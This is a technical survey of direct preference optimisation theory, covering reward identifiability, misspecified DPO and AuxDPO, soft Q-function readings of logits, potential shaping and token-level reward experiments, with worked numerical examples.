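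Unlike adding an offset that depends only on the prompt, dividing by the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards changes the reward differences between completions. In the two-token example, the rewards have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.71 under the reference model. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives rewards of 1.41 for aa, −1.41 for ab, and 0 for ba and bb. At β = 1, this raises the best policy's probability for aa from 0.53 to 0.65.

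The effect is larger when the completions have nearly equal rewards. If the rewards were 0.02, 0, 0.01 and 0.01, the best policy would be almost uniform, with a probability of about 0.25 for aa. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the same standardised rewards as before, so the probability of aa again becomes 0.65. This division is equivalent to multiplying β by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, which changes the objective, though a developer may want that. Skalse and colleagues show that rescaling the rewards also changes the Bradley-Terry preferences.

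### Annotators who don't follow the model

Skalse and colleagues stress that their results for preferences depend heavily on the assumed form of the annotators' errors and on unlimited data. Errors are useful under the Bradley-Terry model. If annotators always chose the better reply, we could infer only the order of the rewards from their choices. The rewards 2, 0, 1, 1 and 10, 0, 1, 1 have the same order, but at β = 1 the best policy generates aa with probability 0.53 for the first set and more than 0.999 for the second.

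If aa always beats ba, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between their implicit rewards grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. The same is true of a pair with only one label, because one response has won every comparison. In practice, shared parameters and a limited number of training steps keep the gap finite, but its size then depends on them as well as on β.

Suppose instead that annotators make a mistake in 10% of comparisons, however different the two replies are. The log odds are then log 9 ≈ 2.2 for aa over ba, for ba over ab, and for aa over ab. No reward fits all three, because the first two gaps add up to 4.4 but the third is only 2.2. DPO therefore fits a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

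Annotators whose choices follow the logistic curve may still be more or less consistent than the model assumes. If they choose according to σ(2(R(x,y₁) − R(x,y₂))), they behave as if every reward were twice as large, and DPO with β = 1 finds the best policy for the original reward with β = 1/2. We can't tell from the comparisons whether the rewards are larger or the annotators are more consistent, so the same β can allow different amounts of drift from the reference policy on different datasets.

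### Completions that nobody compared

The proofs assume that the reference model gives every completion a positive probability and that the data include enough comparisons to link all completions of a prompt. A language model normally satisfies the first assumption, but the second is impossible to satisfy for real texts. Suppose the only comparison in the two-token example is between aa and ba. The loss is lowest when the trained model's probability for aa is e times its probability for ba. A policy that writes aa with probability 0.0073, ba with probability 0.0027 and ab with probability 0.99 achieves this, although ab is the worst completion.

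Both completions have become less probable than under the reference model. The loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between their log ratios. Researchers call such a drop in the preferred completion's probability "likelihood displacement". How a real model distributes the remaining probability among the other completions depends on how its network generalises.

The proofs don't require the compared replies to come from the reference model, but coverage is better when they do. Rafailov and colleagues use the model that generated the replies as the reference whenever it is available. Otherwise, they first train a reference model on the preferred replies, to reduce the mismatch between the reference and the model that generated the replies.

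### Models that cannot represent every policy

The formula for π* assumes that the model can give any probabilities to the completions. But a language model has far fewer parameters than there are completions, so its implicit rewards cover only a small part of all possible rewards. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO selects the implicit reward whose preference probabilities are closest to the true ones, measured by KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. These weights matter only when no implicit reward fits perfectly, in which case they determine which errors the model makes.

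Their example has three replies, a₁, a₂ and a₃, with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy is uniform. The trained policy has a single parameter θ and gives the replies probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. Its implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, up to a common offset, so the policy can favour a₁ over a₃ only by ranking a₂ below both.

If almost all comparisons are between a₁ and a₃, DPO fits their reward difference of 1 by setting βθ = 1. At β = 1, the probabilities of a₁, a₂ and a₃ become 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The best reply, a₂, is now the least likely, and the expected reward falls from 2 to about 1.85. If almost all comparisons are between a₁ and a₂, DPO sets θ = −1/2 instead, and the expected reward rises to about 2.2. In both cases, the annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the data are unlimited, and training finds the exact minimum of the loss.

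Two-stage training with the correct reward can't lower the expected reward in this way. The policy can always stay at the reference model, where the penalty is zero, so the best policy's expected reward must be at least as high as the reference model's. In this example, two-stage training sets θ to about −1, which makes the probability of a₂ about 0.66.

Gopalan and colleagues point out that the reference policy gives each reply a probability of 1/3, so poor coverage does not cause the failure. The cause is the invariance partition. Near the reference model, the reward affects a policy with few parameters only through how much each parameter changes the expected reward. Here the only parameter moves probability between a₁ and a₂, so for large β its best value depends only on the difference between their rewards. Changing the reward of a₃ hardly affects the best policy but does change the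 preferences that involve a₃. The policy therefore no longer determines the preferences, and DPO loses the condition it needs beyond those of two-stage training.

The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number δ to the implicit reward of each completion in the training data. A penalty keeps these numbers close to reward changes that would not affect the best policy near the reference model. In the example, δ must be the same for a₁ and a₂ but can take any value for a₃. The δ for a₃ can then account for the comparisons between a₁ and a₃, while θ has to fit the difference between a₁ and a₂, regardless of which pair is more common in the data.

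Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.4% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Fine-tuning on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, raised its accuracy to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. In some subjects, such as law and history, DPO lowered accuracy while AuxDPO raised it. Training on questions from MMLU-Pro instead made the gap smaller, with DPO reaching 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%.

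These results are consistent with the theory but don't show that misspecification caused DPO's lower scores. The extra numbers could also help by absorbing mislabelled pairs. The comparison included two variants of DPO but not two-stage training, which would have been the most direct test. A finite network certainly can't represent every reward on a prefix tree, but a one-parameter example can't show how large the resulting error is in a model with billions of parameters.

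## Reading a language model's logits as a soft Q-function

The formula for DPO's best policy gives the probability of a whole completion, but a language model generates one token at a time. At each prefix, it gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. *From r to Q* (Rafailov et al.) argues that we can read the logits as a soft Q-function. A Q-function gives the expected future reward after each possible next token, and a soft one also takes the penalty for drift into account.

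### The soft Bellman equations

Without a penalty, the best policy always picks a token with the highest Q-value, so the value of a prefix is the maximum of its Q-values. With a penalty, the best policy spreads its probability over several tokens, and a smoothed maximum takes the place of the ordinary one. Let V(s) be the best attainable future reward from prefix s, net of the penalty, with V = 0 at every finished completion. At γ = 1, the equations for unfinished prefixes are

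Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a | s) + V(s′)

V(s) = β log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/β)

π*(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β)

The formula for Q adds the token's immediate reward, the reference model's part of the penalty and the value of the resulting prefix. The formula for V comes from the calculation that gave DPO's optimal policy, with tokens in place of completions. If all later choices are optimal, the best probabilities p(a) at s maximise the sum over tokens a of p(a)[Q(s, a) − β log p(a)]. These probabilities are proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/β), and the maximum is V(s). As β approaches zero, V(s) approaches the largest Q-value.

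Some papers leave β log π_ref out of Q and weight the sum for V by π_ref instead, which gives the same V and the same policy.

In the two-token example, we work backwards from the finished completions. The reference model gives each token probability 1/2, so β log π_ref is −0.693 at every step.

1. After a, the Q-values are 2 − 0.693 = 1.307 for a and 0 − 0.693 = −0.693 for b. This gives V(a) = log((e² + 1)/2) ≈ 1.434.
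2. After b, both Q-values are 1 − 0.693 = 0.307, and V(b) = 1.
3. At the prompt, the first token earns nothing, so the Q-values are 1.434 − 0.693 = 0.741 for a and 1 − 0.693 = 0.307 for b. This gives V(x) ≈ 1.240.

| Prefix | Next token | Q | Best policy's probability | log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | a | 0.741 | 0.607 | 0.194 |
| x | b | 0.307 | 0.393 | −0.240 |
| a | a | 1.307 | 0.881 | 0.566 |
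| a | b | −0.693 | 0.119 | −1.434 |
| b | a | 0.307 | 0.5 | 0 |
| b | b | 0.307 | 0.5 | 0 |

Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives about 0.534 for aa, 0.072 for ab, and 0.197 each for ba and bb, the same values as the formula for whole completions. V(x) also equals the earlier β log Z(x). The reference model's Q-function gave the two first tokens equal values because that model follows a first a with a or b at random. The soft Q-function gives a higher value to a than to b because the best policy usually follows a first a with another a.

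### DPO token by token

Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and substituting the formula for Q gives

β log(π*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

The left side is the implicit token reward, shown for β = 1 in the last column of the table. The right side is the step reward plus a shaping term with potential V. V is zero at finished completions, so it meets the terminal condition, and the sum along a completion telescopes to R(x,y) − V(x). For aa, the sum is 0.194 + 0.566 = 0.760 = 2 − 1.240. For ab, it is 0.194 − 1.434 = −1.240 = 0 − 1.240.

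V(x) cancels in a comparison of two completions of the same prompt, just as β log Z(x) did in the original derivation. Replacing π* with the model being trained then gives the same DPO loss as before, because the log ratios of the tokens add up to the log ratio of the completion. The token-level derivation doesn't change training, but it gives an interpretation of each token's log ratio and covers rewards that arrive in the middle of a text. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that DPO can learn the best policy for any step reward, provided that the compared texts start from the same prefix and run to the end.

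The equation predates the work of Rafailov and colleagues, who credit Nachum and colleagues (2017) with similar derivations for control problems. They credit the mapping between Q-functions and rewards to IQ-Learn (Garg and colleagues, 2022), which uses it to learn from demonstrations. Watson and colleagues (2023) had already used the log ratio as a reward, which they called "coherent". Rafailov and colleagues add the undiscounted case, which IQ-Learn did not cover, and observe that the log ratio gives the same preference probabilities as the original reward.

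### From rewards to policies and back

Three different maps connect step rewards to a model's probabilities. The table assumes a fixed β and a fixed reference model, and counts dimensions for the two-token tree:

| From | To | Type | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step reward | Soft Q-function | One-to-one | 6 to 6 |
| Soft Q-function | Policy | Many-to-one | 6 to 3 |
| Policy | Class of step rewards that differ by potential shaping | One-to-one | 3 to 3 |

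Policies on this tree have three dimensions, one for the free probability at each of the three unfinished prefixes. Mapping Q-functions to policies loses three dimensions, which correspond to the three free potentials.

Lemma 1 of *From r to Q* concerns the map from step rewards to soft Q-functions. To prove that two different rewards never share a Q-function, Rafailov and colleagues work backwards from the ends of the texts to the first step where the rewards differ. All later rewards are equal, so V(s′) is the same under both, and the Q-values at this step must differ. To prove that every Q-function belongs to some reward, they solve the Bellman equation for the reward:

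r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − β log π_ref(a | s) − V(s′)

This formula also gives a shorter proof that different rewards have different Q-functions. Q determines V, and Q and V together determine r, so rewards with the same Q-function are equal.

It is harder to show that each reward has exactly one Q-function, which can fail in other processes. Suppose a process has one state and one action, which leads back to that state with reward 0. With γ = 1, V equals Q and the Bellman equation becomes Q = Q, so every number is a solution. This doesn't happen in text generation because completions end. V is known at the ends, and the recursion determines every earlier value.

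Rafailov and colleagues note that their proof fails in general processes and depends on never returning to a state. The proof still allows paths to merge. In an appendix, they prove the same lemma for diffusion models, where two runs can reach the same state.

### The general theorem

Skalse and colleagues had published a more general result a year earlier. Their Theorem 3.1 applies to any finite Markov decision process with γ strictly between 0 and 1, including processes with random transitions. They prove that the soft Q-function determines the reward up to S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for an action's possible next states while keeping their expected value the same. The proof rearranges the Bellman equation:

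E[r(s, a, S′)] = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(S′)]

Here S′ is the random next state. The right side depends only on Q, so Q determines the expected reward of every action. These expected rewards also determine Q, because the equation has only one solution when γ is below 1.

Suppose an action leads to one of two states, each with probability 1/2. Rewards of 2 and 0 for reaching them give the same Q-function as rewards of 1 and 1, because the expected reward is 1 either way. Appending a token has only one possible result, so the expected reward is the reward itself and there is nothing to redistribute. Skalse and colleagues note in a footnote that S′-redistribution leaves simpler kinds of reward function unchanged. A step reward r(s, a) is one of these, since it doesn't depend on the next state.

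Lemma 1 is the undiscounted tree case of the theorem by Skalse and colleagues, with two adjustments. They use an entropy bonus, so we have to add β log π_ref to the reward, as before. They also need γ < 1 to guarantee a unique solution, whereas for text the finite length guarantees one at γ = 1.

### Shifting all the logits of a prefix

Adding the same number to every logit at a prefix multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when the softmax divides by their sum. The policy stays the same, but the Q-function changes, and so does the reward that belongs to it. Let B(s) be the number added to every Q-value at prefix s:

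1. The new Q-values are Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + B(s).
2. The number B(s) comes out of the logarithm in the formula for V, so V′(s) = V(s) + B(s).
3. Solving the Bellman equation for the reward gives r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + B(s) − B(s′).

This is potential shaping with Φ = −B. The terminal condition holds automatically because a finished completion has no next token, and so no logits to shift.

For example, adding 5 to both Q-values after a lowers the reward of the first token a from 0 to −5 and raises the rewards of the second token from 2 and 0 to 7 and 5. The totals are still 2 for aa and 0 for ab. Adding 5 to both Q-values at the prompt raises the reward of each first token by 5. There is no earlier token whose reward falls by 5 in return, so every completion's total rises by 5, an offset that depends only on the prompt.

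Skalse and colleagues use the same argument to prove their theorem about policies with an entropy bonus. Two Q-functions give the same softmax probabilities only if they differ by an amount that depends only on the state, and every such difference is a shaping term. The map from policies to classes of rewards is therefore one-to-one.

For a model that samples from a plain softmax, Q = β · logit + B(s), where B(s) is an unknown number that depends on the prefix s. The difference between two logits at the same prefix, multiplied by β, gives the difference between their Q-values. But because B(s) is unknown, one can't compare the logits of two prefixes to find out which prefix is more promising. Neither the usual next-token loss nor the DPO loss constrains B(s), because both depend only on probabilities.

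A different training objective can give a meaning to this level, which the softmax leaves free. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2022) defines a second probability for each text, proportional to the model's ordinary probability for all tokens but the last, times the exponential of the last token's raw logit. This probability is normalised over all texts of the same length, so raising every logit at a prefix makes that prefix more probable. Training then adjusts the level of the logits as well as their differences.

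Soft values can still be recovered from an ordinary model, relative to the prompt's value V(x), if the whole reward arrives with the last token. Every earlier implicit token reward is then V(s′) − V(s), and these rewards sum to V(s) − V(x) from the prompt x to a prefix s. After the first a in the example, the sum is 0.194 = 1.434 − 1.240. This calculation needs the probabilities of both the trained model and the reference model, and it is exact only if the trained model is the best policy for that reward.

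### Which rewards DPO can represent

In Theorem 1, Rafailov and colleagues prove that every class of equivalent step rewards contains one of the form β log(π/π_ref). They head this part of the paper with the claim that DPO can parameterise any dense reward function, meaning one that can reward tokens throughout the text. The theorem is weaker than that, because it is about classes of rewards. For example, one step reward might give the two tokens of "aa" 0 and 2, while an equivalent one gives them 1 and 1. DPO represents both by the same implicit token rewards, 0.194 and 0.566, so it can't recover which reward the annotators had in mind.

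The implicit token reward is the only reward in its class whose soft value is zero at every prefix. This follows from the formula for V, because multiplying the reference probabilities by the exponentials of the log ratios gives the trained model's probabilities, which add up to 1. The original DPO result set one number to zero for each prompt, and the token-level version sets one to zero for each prefix.

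Their definition of equivalence should include the terminal condition. Without it, all step rewards on a prefix tree would be equivalent. The theorem is still sound because it separately requires V, the potential used in its proof, to be zero at terminal states.

### A reward for every model

Rafailov and colleagues conclude from Lemma 1 that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. This is true because one can put any logits into the formula for r, so we can't learn anything from it about what that reward is.

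An untrained model of the two-token example might have arbitrary logits of 1 and 0 at the prompt, 0 and 2 after a, and 3 and 3 after b. With β = 1 and the uniform reference model, the formula gives total rewards of 0.26 for aa, 2.26 for ab, and 0.69 each for ba and bb. The untrained model is exactly optimal for this reward, which ranks ab highest even though ab is the worst completion under the original R. Likewise, a model that writes nonsense is optimal for the reward computed from its own logits, which favours that nonsense.

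The reward also depends on the reference model. If we use the model itself as the reference, every log ratio is zero, so the model is optimal for a reward that treats all completions of a prompt equally. With the uniform reference model, the same model is optimal for a reward that ranks completions by their log probability. Doubling β doubles the implicit rewards. None of these choices changes the model, so we can't tell from its logits alone which reward developers trained it on, or whether they used one at all.

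The preference data and the reference model used in training link a DPO-trained model to a particular reward. The conclusion from Lemma 1 guarantees only that DPO's way of writing rewards in terms of probabilities doesn't exclude any reward. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the reward for a given model may not be smooth or well-behaved.

### The same recursion from the chain rule

In a paper first posted in December 2025 and revised in 2026, Blondel and colleagues reach the soft Bellman equation by comparing autoregressive models with energy-based models, rather than by starting from reinforcement learning. An energy-based model scores a whole completion and assigns it a probability proportional to the exponential of that score. With β = 1, the best policy under a drift penalty is an energy-based model with the score R(x,y) + log π_ref(y | x). Training a language model on a reward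 therefore amounts to fitting an autoregressive model to an energy-based one.

Their conversion from one type of model to the other starts from the chain rule of probability. In the two-token example it works as follows:

1. Give each completion the weight π_ref(y | x) · exp R(x,y). The weights are 1.85 for aa, 0.25 for ab, and 0.68 each for ba and bb.
2. For each prefix, add up the weights of all completions that start with it. The sums are 2.10 for a, 1.36 for b and 3.46 for the prompt.
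3. Divide each sum by that of the prefix one token shorter. The first token is a with probability 2.10/3.46 = 0.607, and another a follows it with probability 1.85/2.10 = 0.881.

These are the same probabilities as before, although no step uses an objective or a best action. The soft values can also be computed from the sums. Dividing the sum for a by the reference probability of the first token gives 2.10/0.5, whose logarithm is V(a) = 1.434. Blondel and colleagues prove that the map from step rewards to next-token scores is one-to-one in general, and that the soft value at the prompt is the logarithm of the energy-based model's normalising sum.

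Because text generation has no cycles, the recursion for the soft Q-function stops after at most T steps and gives the solution directly. In a process with cycles, finding the soft Q-function usually requires repeating an update until it converges, and the standard guarantee of convergence requires γ < 1.

Converting logits to step rewards takes far less computation than converting rewards to logits. For one completion, the first conversion takes a number of operations proportional to the vocabulary size times the length, because each step needs only a sum over next tokens. Converting rewards to logits requires a sum over every possible completion, and the number of completions grows exponentially with the length. Computing exact logits this way is infeasible for a realistic reward, so training has to approximate them.

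When the data consist of prompts and example completions, no conversion between energy-based and autoregressive models is necessary. Blondel and colleagues prove that if both kinds of model can represent any function, their lowest attainable average loss is the same. Training a language model in the usual way, to predict each token from the true preceding tokens, can therefore reach the same distribution as fitting an energy-based model to whole completions. In their tests on tiny synthetic models, the two converged to the same loss and had similar losses throughout training.

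### What this implies about planning ahead

Blondel and colleagues conclude that autoregressive models can look ahead even though they generate one token at a time, provided that they learn the right scores. In the two-token example, neither first token earns any reward, but the best policy chooses a with probability 0.607 because of what can follow it. A model that matches the best policy's next-token probabilities must therefore reflect the values of later choices. The fact that a model outputs a distribution over only one token doesn't show that it is unable to plan.

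The result doesn't establish whether or how a trained network achieves this. V(s) summarises every possible continuation, and the network has to compute it from the prefix alone. It might consider possible continuations internally, or it might have learned that certain prefixes usually turn out well, and both methods give the same probabilities. The theorem also applies to text produced without planning. If a coin toss decides every token, the distribution over completions still has an energy-based form and soft values.

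The question matters in practice because Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argued that next-token training is short-sighted and causes planning failures. Blondel and colleagues reply that the best solution to the training problem does take future tokens into account, so any failure must come from not reaching that solution. This doesn't settle the disagreement, since next-token training could itself make the solution hard to reach. In their limitations section, they state that the equivalence of the minima does not account for optimisation or approximation errors, and they leave open whether the next-token scores are harder to learn than the rewards.

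They do bound the effect of approximation errors. The KL divergence between the two models is at most 2T times the largest error in any next-token score, where T is the maximum completion length in tokens. With completions of up to 1,000 tokens and errors of at most 0.01, the bound is 20, which still allows the models to be very different. They also cite a theorem that a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, can make the errors arbitrarily small, but the theorem requires the network's internal vectors to grow with the vocabulary.

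Blondel and colleagues are less cautious in their lay summary for the International Conference on Machine Learning (2026), where they write that a model that learns to predict the next word perfectly is "inherently acting as if it had planned out its entire response in advance". This is defensible only if the model's predictions are perfect and "as if" is not taken to mean that the model actually plans.

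### Implicit token rewards as changes in prospects

When the reward arrives only at the end, the implicit reward of every earlier token is V(s′) − V(s), the change in the text's prospects when the token is added. This does not measure how good the token is, since a necessary token can score zero and a token in a good completion can score below zero.

In the two-token example, the second token of ba has an implicit reward of 0, although the completion earns 1, because both possible second tokens lead to the same reward. The first token, b, has an implicit reward of −0.240 because choosing it rules out earning 2. Similarly, if a proof contains a wrong step from which it can't recover, an ideal policy's implicit rewards would put most of the penalty on that step and almost none on the steps that follow. A closing bracket that the reference model already writes with near certainty would also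 score close to zero, even if the bracket is necessary.

Rafailov and colleagues show that if the reference model chooses the token, the average implicit token reward at a prefix is −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π). This is negative whenever the two models differ, so a reward of zero is above average. In the example, the average is −0.023 at the prompt and −0.434 after a.

The value of a partial text also depends on which model will write the rest. This matters for methods that use small models to steer a large one. These methods multiply the large model's probability for each token by the ratio of a small trained model's probability to its reference model's, raised to some power. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as adding the small model's advantages to the large model's log probabilities.

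Suppose the large model chooses the first token with equal probabilities but follows a first a with another a only 10% of the time. With β = 1 and its own probabilities as the reference, V(a) falls to log(0.1 · e² + 0.9) ≈ 0.49, while V(b) is still 1, and the best policy starts with a only 38% of the time. But steering with the log ratios in the table raises the probability of starting with a from 50% to 61%. Steering gives the second token the right probabilities, because no choices follow it, but gets the first token's wrong, because that token's log ratio depends on how the small model would continue.

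### Mistaking advantage for reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, study a related confusion. They use the ordinary optimal advantage, the Q-value of an action minus the highest Q-value in the same state, with no penalty for drift. It is zero for the best action and negative for any other. The implicit token rewards approach it as β goes to zero:

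| Token | Implicit reward, β = 1 | Implicit reward, β = 0.1 | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token a | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0 |
| First token b | −0.24 | −0.86 | −1 |
| a, after a | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0 |
| b, after a | −1.43 | −1.93 | −2 |
| a or b, after b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rafailov and colleagues also call the implicit token reward an advantage, which is correct if Q leaves out the reference term. With the convention used here, Q − V equals β log π, and subtracting β log π_ref gives the implicit token reward.

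Most methods assume that people compare two pieces of behaviour by adding up the rewards in each. Knox and colleagues consider whether people instead judge by regret, which is how far the choices made fall short of the best ones. In their example, two short paths come from a task where every step has a reward of −1. Both paths have a total reward of −2, so a person who adds up rewards chooses each with probability 1/2. But one path is optimal and the other has a regret of 4, so a person who judges by regret prefers the optimal path with probability σ(4) ≈ 0.98. In earlier work, Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted human choices better than total reward did.

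Knox and colleagues note that the two models agree when transitions are deterministic and both pieces start in the same state and run to a terminal state. Comparisons of finished replies to one prompt meet these conditions. The regret of a finished reply is the highest attainable reward for the prompt minus R(x,y), and the first term cancels because it is the same for both replies. We therefore can't tell from these comparisons which model describes how people judge, but we could from comparisons of unfinished replies. In the two-token example, the prefixes a and b have both earned no reward so far, but starting with b has a regret of 1, so an annotator who judges by regret would prefer a with probability 0.73.

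If people's preferences depend on regret but a method assumes they depend on summed rewards, the method learns an estimate of the optimal advantage function. Knox and colleagues ask what happens when developers use this estimate as a reward. If the advantages are exact, using them as rewards is a form of potential shaping, with the highest attainable return from each state as the potential. The optimal policies therefore stay the same, and an agent needs to look only one step ahead, so further reinforcement learning wastes computation.

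Using estimated advantages as rewards can cause trouble because the highest estimate in a state may not be exactly zero. In a process with cycles, an agent may then gain reward by looping forever, or lose reward by continuing at all. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests in small grid worlds, comparing using the estimates as rewards with choosing the action that has the highest estimate. Performance differed in 75 tests, and in 73 of those the sign of the most rewarding loop's total reward correctly predicted which method did better. When they shifted the estimates so that the highest value in every state was zero, the two methods performed identically.

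A prefix tree has no loops, but completions differ in length, so a similar error is possible. If a reward model scores individual tokens and all its training comparisons are between replies of equal length, adding 0.1 to every token's score doesn't change its predictions for those comparisons. But a policy trained on the shifted scores would gain an extra 20 in reward by writing 200 more tokens. DPO's implicit token rewards can't shift this way, because adding 0.1 to all of them at a prefix would require the model's next-token probabilities there to add up to more than 1.

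## Experiments with token-level rewards

A developer can spread a completion's reward over its tokens without changing the best policy, as long as each completion's total stays the same. Whether this helps training is an empirical question, and a better test score can have several causes. The token rewards may identify which tokens made a reply good or bad, which researchers call credit assignment. Earlier feedback may also make learning faster or steadier, regardless of which tokens receive the reward. Or the new rewards may add up to different totals, so that training optimizes a different objective that happens to do well on the test.

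### Spreading a reward by attention

Chan and colleagues took their token rewards from the reward model itself. Reward models are usually transformers, in which attention weights determine how much each position draws on every other position. The reward comes from the last position, so the weights there give a rough idea of which tokens the reward model used. Their method, Attention Based Credit, has three steps:

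1. The policy writes a whole completion, and the reward model gives it a reward R(x,y).
2. The software averages the attention weights in the reward model's last layer and rescales them so that the weights α_t of the generated tokens add up to 1.
3. Token t earns c · α_t · R(x,y), and the last token earns a further (1 − c) · R(x,y). The mixing weight c lies between 0 and 1.

This takes almost no extra computation, because the reward model calculates the attention weights anyway. It does require the policy and the reward model to use the same tokens.

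Chan and colleagues compared the method with ordinary training, where the last token earns the whole reward, and with uniform spreading, where every token earns an equal share. Within each task, all methods used the PPO algorithm with the same settings and the same kind of drift penalty. GPT-2 wrote film reviews, and a classifier rewarded positive ones. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, summarised Reddit posts. A 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model answered requests from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. The table gives the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals:

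| Task | Attention | Last token only | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 |
| Summaries | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 |
| Dialogue | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 |

In dialogue, uniform spreading achieved 0.66 of the 0.77 improvement even though it contains no information about which tokens matter, so most of that gain came from earlier feedback. The film reviews are better evidence of credit assignment, because uniform spreading did worse than ordinary training there and attention did better. Using the policy's attention weights instead of the reward model's gave about the same reward as ordinary training, so the reward model's weights seem to contain useful information. On summaries, the intervals overlap.

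The method also learned faster, matching ordinary training's highest reward on film reviews in fewer than half the steps. When Chan and colleagues forced the reviews to be longer, up to 140–160 tokens, ordinary training often collapsed after finding a good policy, while every method with token rewards, including spreading the reward uniformly, remained stable. They did not search widely for better settings, so ordinary training might have been stable with different ones.

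A higher reward-model score doesn't guarantee a better reply. As a separate check, an automated judge preferred the attention-trained dialogue model's replies to the ordinary model's 69% of the time. There was no such comparison with uniform spreading.

### Rewards that depend on later tokens

Chan and colleagues prove that their method is potential shaping and conclude that it can't change the optimal policy. Their potential Φ(s) is R times the total attention weight of the tokens written so far. This weight is 1 at the end of the text, so Φ ends at R instead of zero. Adding the shaping term to the original reward therefore gives every completion a total of 2R, which changes the optimal policy in the same way as halving the drift penalty's coefficient β. The mixed version avoids this problem because its total is cR + (1 − c)R = R. The total is also R at c = 1, where Chan and colleagues warn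 that their guarantee fails.

In the mixed version too, a token's reward depends on the tokens after it, because both R and the attention weights come from the finished text. To handle this, the proof defines Φ(s) using the completion that the current policy would generate from s, so the potential changes whenever the policy does. As in the earlier example of a potential that depended on the next token, this can give a misleading training signal to PPO and similar algorithms, which credit a token only with rewards from that token onwards.

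Suppose R(ab) is 1 instead of 0 in the two-token example. The attention weight on the second token is 0.1 for aa and 0.9 for ab. At c = 1, the reward for the second token is 0.1 · 2 = 0.2 in aa and 0.9 · 1 = 0.9 in ab. A learner that has already written a would therefore prefer b next, although aa is the better completion. The totals are still 2 and 1, but most of the reward for aa has gone to the first token, which the learner can no longer change. In this example, the same error occurs for every c above about 0.59.

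The experiments show no sign of this error, though the shaping theorem does not rule it out. On film reviews, the average reward rose steadily with c and was highest around c = 1.

Attention weights are also never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as R. A false statement in a good reply therefore receives a positive reward if the reward model attended to it.

### Remaining length as a potential

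Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, trained a network to predict how much text is still to come. They give every token before the end a reward of −(1 − γ), so a prefix with ℓ tokens left has a discounted return of

−(1 − γ^ℓ)

With γ = 0.999, this is about −0.10 when 100 tokens remain and −0.63 when 1,000 remain. The training data are the lengths of sampled completions, which need no human labels. A network with 32 billion parameters, given only the prompt, predicted completion length with a mean relative error of 9.8% for mathematics, 14.9% for code and 17.1% for instruction following.

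In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues propose using the prediction as a potential. They set it to zero at the end-of-sequence token, freeze the network while the policy trains, and use the same discount factor for the shaping term and the original reward. The shaping theorem applies under these conditions. Freezing the network is not necessary, however, since Devlin and Kudenko's result allows a potential to change if the shaping term uses each state's potential at the time of the visit.

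A discount factor γ below 1 makes the original objective favour short texts, and shaping preserves this preference. At γ = 0.999, a correct answer worth 1 counts as 0.90 after 100 tokens and 0.37 after 1,000. Setting γ = 1 in both the objective and the shaping term removes the preference. The network's predictions can still serve as the potential, because any function of the prefix can.

Zhang and colleagues used the network only to predict and control the length of text from existing models, and did not train a policy with these rewards. They shortened answers by raising the probability of tokens after which the network predicted less remaining text, which can reduce accuracy. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one model solved 60.0% of problems with an average of 6,595 tokens. When steered towards shorter answers, it solved 54.2% with 5,611 tokens. A version trained with a length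 penalty solved 51.3% with 5,599 tokens.

The predictions clearly contain information about length, but they may be a poor guide for learning to solve problems. Unlike getting closer to the goal in a maze, getting closer to the end of a text is progress only if the answer will be right. A learner could first learn to stop early because doing so earns intermediate rewards, and then have to unlearn this habit when it receives the final reward.

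### Error spotting and search with a DPO model

The implicit token rewards of a DPO-trained model provide another set of token scores without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues examined them by training Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on human comparisons of Reddit summaries.

In their main example, Rafailov and colleagues used a post whose writer had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and received an offer of 38,000 for an entry-level job. They edited a correct summary of the post so that the offer became 250,000 and the job became a management position. The implicit rewards were low at both errors and changed little elsewhere. The second error received a low reward even though its prefix already contained the first.

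One would expect this from a near-optimal policy, because an implicit token reward measures how much a token changes the text's expected reward. But the errors were conspicuous, and an error rate can't be estimated from a few chosen examples. Scoring the same tokens by the reference model's probabilities would help show whether DPO had added anything, since an ordinary language model may also assign a low probability to a salary of 250,000 in this context. Rafailov and colleagues describe the result as qualitative and call for larger studies.

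They also tested whether search could exploit the implicit rewards. Search methods for text often add up the rewards of the next few tokens and use a value function to estimate the rest. For a path from prompt x to prefix s, the soft Bellman equations give

Σ [r(s_t, a_t) + β log π_ref(a_t | s_t)] + V(s) = V(x) + β Σ log π*(a_t | s_t)

V(x) is the same for every path, so the path with the highest score on the left side is also the most probable under the best policy. In the two-token example, starting with a gives 0 − 0.693 + 1.434 = 0.741 on the left side and 1.240 + log 0.607 = 0.741 on the right. So if the model is the best policy, a separate value function is unnecessary.

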